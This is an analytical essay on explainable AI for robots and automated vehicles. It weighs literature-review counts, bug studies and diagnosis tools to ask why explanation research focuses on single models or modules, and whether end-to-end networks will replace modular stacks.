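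In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and the robot's relevant internal states. The IEEE 7001 standard, which Winfield also worked on, grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for each audience, including accident investigators. A manufacturer can therefore specify how much an investigator should be able to find out, independently of what it tells users.

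The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal requirement. High-risk AI systems must record events automatically, and their providers must keep the logs for at least six months. Providers must also give the organisations that use a system enough information to interpret its output. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Cars mostly fall under separate EU vehicle-safety rules, which require event data recorders in automated vehicles.

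The Act describes what the logs should make possible, such as identifying situations that pose a risk, but does not list which messages between a robot's modules they must contain. A manufacturer could log every command and error and still leave out the position estimate that sent the robot to the wrong counter.

### Whether diagnosis is explanation

One could object that none of this is explanation in the sense of the earlier sections, because it covers only failures, comes after the event and serves experts. A passenger who asks why the car hasn't overtaken learns little from the name of a C++ class. Sakai and Nagai's definition requires an explanation to supply what the particular person receiving it lacks.

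The same definition also supports the other side. An engineer who expected Apollo to overtake lacks only one fact, that the filter removes too many paths. Once she knows it, the car's behaviour makes sense. The passenger could get a version of the same answer, "I expected the car in front to pull out." HINT doesn't produce that sentence, but its first phase identifies the false prediction that the sentence describes.

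The other two limits are less strict than they seem. The shuttle gives its diagnosis during the journey to a driver without technical training, and the simulated spacecraft diagnoses its camera within seconds. But both still deal only with faults. This limit is more fundamental, because HINT and the shuttle's monitors need a broken rule to start from, so they cannot explain why a robot took a long detour for a good reason without breaking any rule.

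ROCAS is easier to extend. Its search needs a simulator and a test of whether the accident happened, and an engineer could replace that test with one for any other surprising outcome. ROCAS could then answer contrastive questions about ordinary behaviour, such as why a robot went through the hallway and not the living room. It would look for the smallest change to the scene that sends the robot through the living room, which might be opening a closed door. However, Feng and colleagues tried ROCAS only on accidents, and using it on a home robot would first require a simulator of the home.

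## Whether research concentrates on single models, and why

Engineers routinely diagnose faults across a whole driving stack, but they seldom call this explainable AI. Love and colleagues write that, among researchers who do use the term, work on robots typically explains individual modules or gives everything to one central system. They cite studies that explain how a robot works out whom to address, navigates, handles objects, and plans its movements or tasks. These examples don't show that such work dominates, but several literature reviews contain enough detail for a rough count.

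### Robots: one module more often than one model

Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues began with 803 search results and kept 22 papers that present a method for explaining a robot's behaviour. They sorted the skills used in each paper's experiments into five groups: perception, navigation, manipulation, decision-making and interaction. They report how often each group occurs, but not how many groups each paper covers. Counting their entries paper by paper gives these figures:

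| Skill groups in the experiments | Papers | Of these, papers that propose a way to evaluate explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12 | 6 |
| Two | 8 | 5 |
| Three | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 1 | 0 |

Just over half of the papers cover a single group. Navigation appears in 16 papers and interaction in only one. Eighteen papers use only simulation, three use only a real robot, and one uses both.

The paper that covers all five groups uses a language model to read a robot's logs. Two of the review's three authors helped write it, and it was one of eight papers the reviewers had picked by hand before their search. Six of those eight are among the final 22, so the sample partly reflects what the reviewers already knew, although their search also found six of the eight.

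Skill groups correspond only roughly to modules, since navigation alone usually needs localisation, a map and at least one planner. The entries also describe what researchers tested, which may be less than their method could explain. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues' program, which explains a robot's behaviour from its ROS logs, counts as navigation because they tested it on navigation, but other modules write logs too.

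Only two of the 22 papers clearly explain a learned model. Both use Q-values to explain reinforcement-learning agents, and one is Cruz and colleagues' study of the simulated robot in six rooms. At least six explain plans or planners. Others base their explanations on behaviour trees, logs or formal vocabularies. The claim that research explains one module at a time therefore fits these papers much better than the claim that it explains one model at a time.

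The older review by Anjomshoae and colleagues is of limited help because it excluded research on interpreting machine learning and didn't count modules. Only three of its 62 papers built their explanations on neural networks, but the exclusion makes that figure a poor measure of how common such research was. Nine papers used a belief-desire-intention architecture, in which a program stores explicit beliefs and goals and chooses its actions from them. Another 18 used a method of their own, and 22 didn't state one. The review did observe that architectures for robots and software agents typically divide decisions among several modules, and that most of these architectures don't support explanation.

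### Driving networks and VLAs

The picture is different for automated vehicles. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues sorted 135 papers from 2018 to 2023 by the driving operation they explain. They also separated explanations for road users from technical ones, which deal with the sensor data and algorithms behind a decision. Their classification adds up as follows, with one paper listed under both control and perception:

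| Driving operation | All papers | Technical papers |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 89 | 37 |
| Perception | 24 | 18 |
| Planning | 16 | 16 |
| Integrated | 5 | 3 |
| Localisation | 2 | 2 |

Only five papers, or about 4%, come under integrated operations. More than half of the papers in the control row are about communicating with people, some about handing control back to a driver and others about signalling to pedestrians. These studies can explain what the car is doing without examining any module, so the control row is broader than it looks. Leaving them out hardly changes the result, though, because only three of the 75 technical papers are integrated.

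The share of papers on perception, about 18%, is only slightly higher than in the robotics sample (three of 22). But Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report that methods for explaining how a car interprets a scene mostly use gradients, which usually means that they explain a neural network. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) likewise define their systematic review, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, around AI for perception and planning. They identify five ways explainable AI can make driving safer, including networks that are interpretable by design, simpler surrogate models, and monitors that people can understand. They also propose a modular framework, SafeX, to combine such methods, which suggests that they see a need to join the separate explanations. SafeX is a concept rather than a tested system.

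Research on VLAs fits the claim about single models best, and some of it covers only part of a model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) examines how two VLAs respond to changes in the wording of an instruction. It focuses on the action expert of π₀.₅ and the action decoder of GR00T N1.7, the parts that turn internal representations into movements. One of its techniques, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another to see which ones change the output. However, the focus on single networks is expected here, because a VLA is a single network by definition. How far these studies support the claim about the whole field depends on how much of robot explanation research they make up, and none of these reviews measures that.

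### What the searches leave out

These counts depend heavily on the words the reviewers searched for. In their main search, Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues searched titles, abstracts and keywords for "explainability", or the phrase "explainable autonomous robot", together with a word for robots. This search would miss a paper on fault localisation in driving software, or one on interpreting VLAs that never uses the word "explainability". They also excluded papers whose main aim was something other than explaining robots, and anything not published in a journal or at a conference. Their newest papers date from 2023, before most of the VLA studies and before HEXAR.

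The literature a review finds depends on what it searches for. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* searched for terms such as "self-explaining" and "self-diagnosing" together with "system", without requiring any mention of robots. It narrowed 507 results to 105 papers, almost five times as many as Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues kept. The review describes explainable AI as limited to AI models, and self-explainability as aimed at complex technical systems in general.

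Not all of those systems are robots, and some of the papers use ordinary explainable AI, so the two samples aren't directly comparable. Still, the review shows that many researchers have written about systems that explain themselves. It also reports that most of their approaches are conceptual and few have been implemented in practice. Working, tested programs that explain whole systems may therefore be scarcer than interest in the problem.

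### Is the network the opaque part?

Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that experiments are narrow because explaining a robot is hard, and limiting the problem to a few skills makes a method easier to analyse. This is the reviewers' own explanation, since they didn't ask the researchers. The other reasons below are also inferences about researchers' choices, though there is good evidence for some of the facts behind them.

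The best-documented reason for concentrating on single models is that neural networks are hard to understand. Kuznietsov and colleagues start from the problem that complex AI makes a car's safety harder to assure, and Anjomshoae and colleagues note that most earlier reviews were about explaining black-box models. An engineer can read a planner's code line by line, but she would learn nothing from reading a network's seven billion parameters.

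This motive can't account for the many robotics papers that explain planners. A robot can puzzle people even when every line of its code is readable, because they can't see the code or don't know which line mattered.

The software around a network also causes more trouble than one would expect from readable code. In *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) examined 885 bugs from 80 projects that use AI to control robots. About 74% of the bugs affected advanced functions such as perception, grasping, learned control and simulation. Yet only 13.3% had causes specific to this kind of robot, and only 3.5% came from an AI model or its data. Most were ordinary programming errors. The most common causes were variables with wrong values (19.7%), missing or misused access checks (18.6%) and incorrect calls to other software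 (14.0%).

Ordinary errors can also look like errors in the network. In 104 cases, the symptom was unreliable output from the robot's AI. Liao and colleagues classified 79 of these as having conventional causes, including 28 wrong assignments. If a program labels the camera's red channel as blue before passing the image to a detector, the detector may miss a red cup. A saliency map might show that the network ignored the cup, but the mistake is in a line of code that runs before the network.

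The study undercounts the errors of learned models because it counts only bugs that developers reported and discussed in public repositories. If a detector misses one cup in twenty, its developers will probably regard that as limited accuracy and not file a bug report, and there may be no line of code to repair. By contrast, in Shen and colleagues' tests of a modular robot arm, most failures were failed grasps, many of which a network had scored highly. Simulation accounts for about a quarter of the bugs Liao and colleagues counted, and a person watching a robot at home would never encounter most of those.

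The two kinds of evidence are compatible, since networks may cause a large share of failures in use while ordinary code causes many failures that people would blame on the network. The opacity of networks is a good reason to study them, but it is weak evidence that a particular failure began there.

### Methods that need a fixed input and output

Most standard methods have formulas that require a function to explain. A gradient map needs an output to differentiate, while LIME and Shapley values need a list of inputs to switch off. This requirement also helps explain the interest in planners, which opacity does not, because a planner that turns a map into a path is a function too. A whole stack is harder to treat as a function because of the timing and feedback problems described earlier.

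But researchers can treat a whole stack as a function if they define the input and output differently, for example as a traffic scene and whether the car crashes. Feng and colleagues' ROCAS does roughly this when it changes a scene in a simulator and replays the drive. The obstacle is mostly time. If an explanation needs 1,000 altered inputs, a detector that takes 20 milliseconds per image can process them in 20 seconds, but replaying a one-minute drive 1,000 times at normal speed takes almost 17 hours. If messages arrive at slightly different times in each run, the engineer may also have to repeat every altered drive to separate the effect of the change from chance. Running each drive five times would take about three and a half days.

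A doctoral student with one computer can run many more experiments on a detector than on a complete car, although a faster simulator or a more selective search would reduce the difference. This difference probably influences the choice of topic.

### Sharing models, benchmarks and stacks

A second practical advantage of single models is that separate teams can study the same one. Grant and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* all examined π₀.₅. When Jin and colleagues got weak results from a steering method that had worked for others, they could compare that method with their own on the same network.

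Shared benchmarks similarly make it easier to study comparable driving models. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists four: nuPlan, Bench2Drive, NAVSIM and WOD-E2E. They score the quality of a car's planning, so a team can't raise its score by explaining its car better. The benchmarks therefore can't by themselves account for the focus on single models in explanation research.

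Researchers can share stacks. ROCAS and HINT both used the open-source driving system Apollo. Liao and colleagues packaged all 80 of their projects in Docker containers, which bundle a program with the other software it needs to run. Selecting the projects and checking that they worked took about eight person-months, or roughly two working days for each project they kept. Collecting and reproducing the bugs took another six person-months.

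That takes considerable effort, but it is well within the reach of a funded group. A container still doesn't include the robot, its sensors or the kitchen where it failed. Liao and colleagues also had to leave out closed systems such as Tesla's Optimus. The documented facts therefore support a weaker version of this reason, which is that sharing a working stack takes more effort than sharing a model, and many commercial stacks are not available at all.

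### Knowing the right answer

To check an explanation of a whole robot's behaviour, a researcher needs to know what caused it. Love and colleagues staged situations with a known root cause and checked whether each explanation contained it. Zheng and colleagues inserted faults into driving software. Without such preparation, a researcher whose home robot returns with no coffee has a log and several possible causes, but no confirmed cause to check an explanation against.

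Evaluation is a weak point in research on robot explanations. Half of the 22 papers that Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues reviewed propose no way to evaluate their explanations. The share may be higher in the wider literature, because the review excluded papers with low quality scores, and having an evaluation method raised a paper's score. Of the papers that Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed, 32% had no evaluation. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* found no accepted standard for evaluating systems that explain themselves.

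The lack of known answers to check explanations against favours single models less clearly than it seems to. Randomisation tests can rule out a saliency map but can't confirm that one is correct. In a stack, a planted fault provides a known answer, and so does a real bug once engineers have repaired it, at least about which code was wrong. Researchers can also plant a cause in a network, for example by training a detector on pictures in which every cup stands on a blue table, but they then have to check that the network learned to use the table. If a lack of known answers were the main obstacle, research on explaining stacks might be further ahead than it is.

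Many researchers also avoid the need for known answers by measuring something else. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues list measures such as how brief, credible or understandable people find an explanation, how long it takes to produce and how many words it contains. None of these requires knowing the true cause, so they work equally well for a single module and a whole robot. The lack of known answers is well documented, but the claim that it narrows research to single models or modules is a weak inference.

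### Separate research fields

Explaining a whole robot may require one method for its neural network, another for its planner, a study of its users and a trace of its software. Experts in these often work in different fields. Sakai and Nagai distinguish explainable AI, explainable planning, explainable reinforcement learning and explainable robots, and find too little organisation across them. Explainable planning has had its own workshops since 2018. Sakai and Nagai leave explainable AI out of their survey, and Anjomshoae and colleagues leave out the interpretation of machine learning.

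The papers in Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues' sample come from journals on human-robot interaction, robotics, neural computing and logic programming. This is some evidence that robot explanation researchers publish in different places, although the same search found most of the papers.

These boundaries don't prove that researchers ignore each other, since every review has to limit its scope and its authors may know the excluded literature well. Some researchers also work on both sides. Gyevnar and Wang helped write the review of explainable AI for driving and also developed CEMA, which explains a car's decisions with simulated traffic. HEXAR combines methods from several fields.

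Separate fields may produce separate explainers, or the differences between networks, plans and logs may have led to separate fields. Counting how often papers in each field cite the others would help establish how separate the fields are, but it wouldn't show whether the division between them came first.

### Whether end-to-end models will replace the stack

A more ambitious defence of the focus on single models is that if one network eventually replaces the whole stack, explaining that network will explain the robot. Work on connections between modules would then become obsolete, and research on single models would have been good preparation.

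Current designs give this argument some support. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review, reports that engineers often design VLAs to work end to end, pairing a vision-language model with an action decoder. Li and colleagues' panel also described a move towards end-to-end designs in industry. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* explains the appeal for driving. In a modular car, engineers may tune perception for a detection score that has little to do with good planning, and the prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner can't use well. Training the parts together for the final driving behaviour addresses these mismatches.

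According to the same survey, however, "end-to-end" has acquired too many meanings. The systems it covers still have internal structure, and can contain one part that represents other vehicles and another that chooses a path. They count as end-to-end because engineers organise their learned representations, training goals and planning components around the car's final behaviour. Training the parts together may make the car drive better, but it can also make its behaviour harder to explain, because engineers have not specified what every number passed between the parts means.

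Robots that use large models also run other software. *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that vision-language models typically can't produce low-level robot actions, so policies, planners or controllers have to handle trajectories, commands and continuous correction. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes over part of this work, but the typical AI-controlled robot that Liao and colleagues describe still has a separate layer for sensors, command execution, interfaces and settings. Their 80 projects include nine commercial ones, among them software for Unitree's robots and Nvidia's GR00T N1.

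Learned models can add modules to a robot. Love and colleagues describe COPAL, an architecture with separate levels for reasoning, planning and generating motion. Each level is a language-model agent that exchanges information with the others. When such agents replace hand-written modules, more of the robot is learned, but it still has a stack of modules. COPAL's developers mention explanation as future work. Love and colleagues also cite research in which modular systems found objects more successfully than end-to-end ones in real buildings, although end-to-end systems can do well in simulation. Some developers may therefore have a reason to keep modules for their performance, besides any benefit for explanation.

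Surveys and public code are indirect evidence about the machines that companies sell. A manufacturer could run a much more unified network than any in Liao and colleagues' sample, or could surround a published network with many private safety checks. Technical reports could settle this for a particular robot by listing the programs that run between the network and the motors and describing when those programs can override the network. The continued use of separate components in 2025 and 2026 is well documented, but on the available evidence, the forecast that stacks will disappear is speculation.

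If a speed limit or safety monitor can override a network, explaining the network won't fully explain the robot's movements. Removing these safeguards wouldn't make the network easy to explain, because the problem of composition also arises inside it, in how one part affects the next. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* examines where inside the action components a network processes a changed instruction.

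The defence is right that as learned models take over more decisions, more explanations will have to involve those models. If a network chooses the route, controls how the robot grasps a cup and decides when to stop trying, a program that reads only the messages between modules will find few reasons for the robot's actions. Research on how networks work internally will become more useful for explaining whole robots, even if most robots never consist of a single network.
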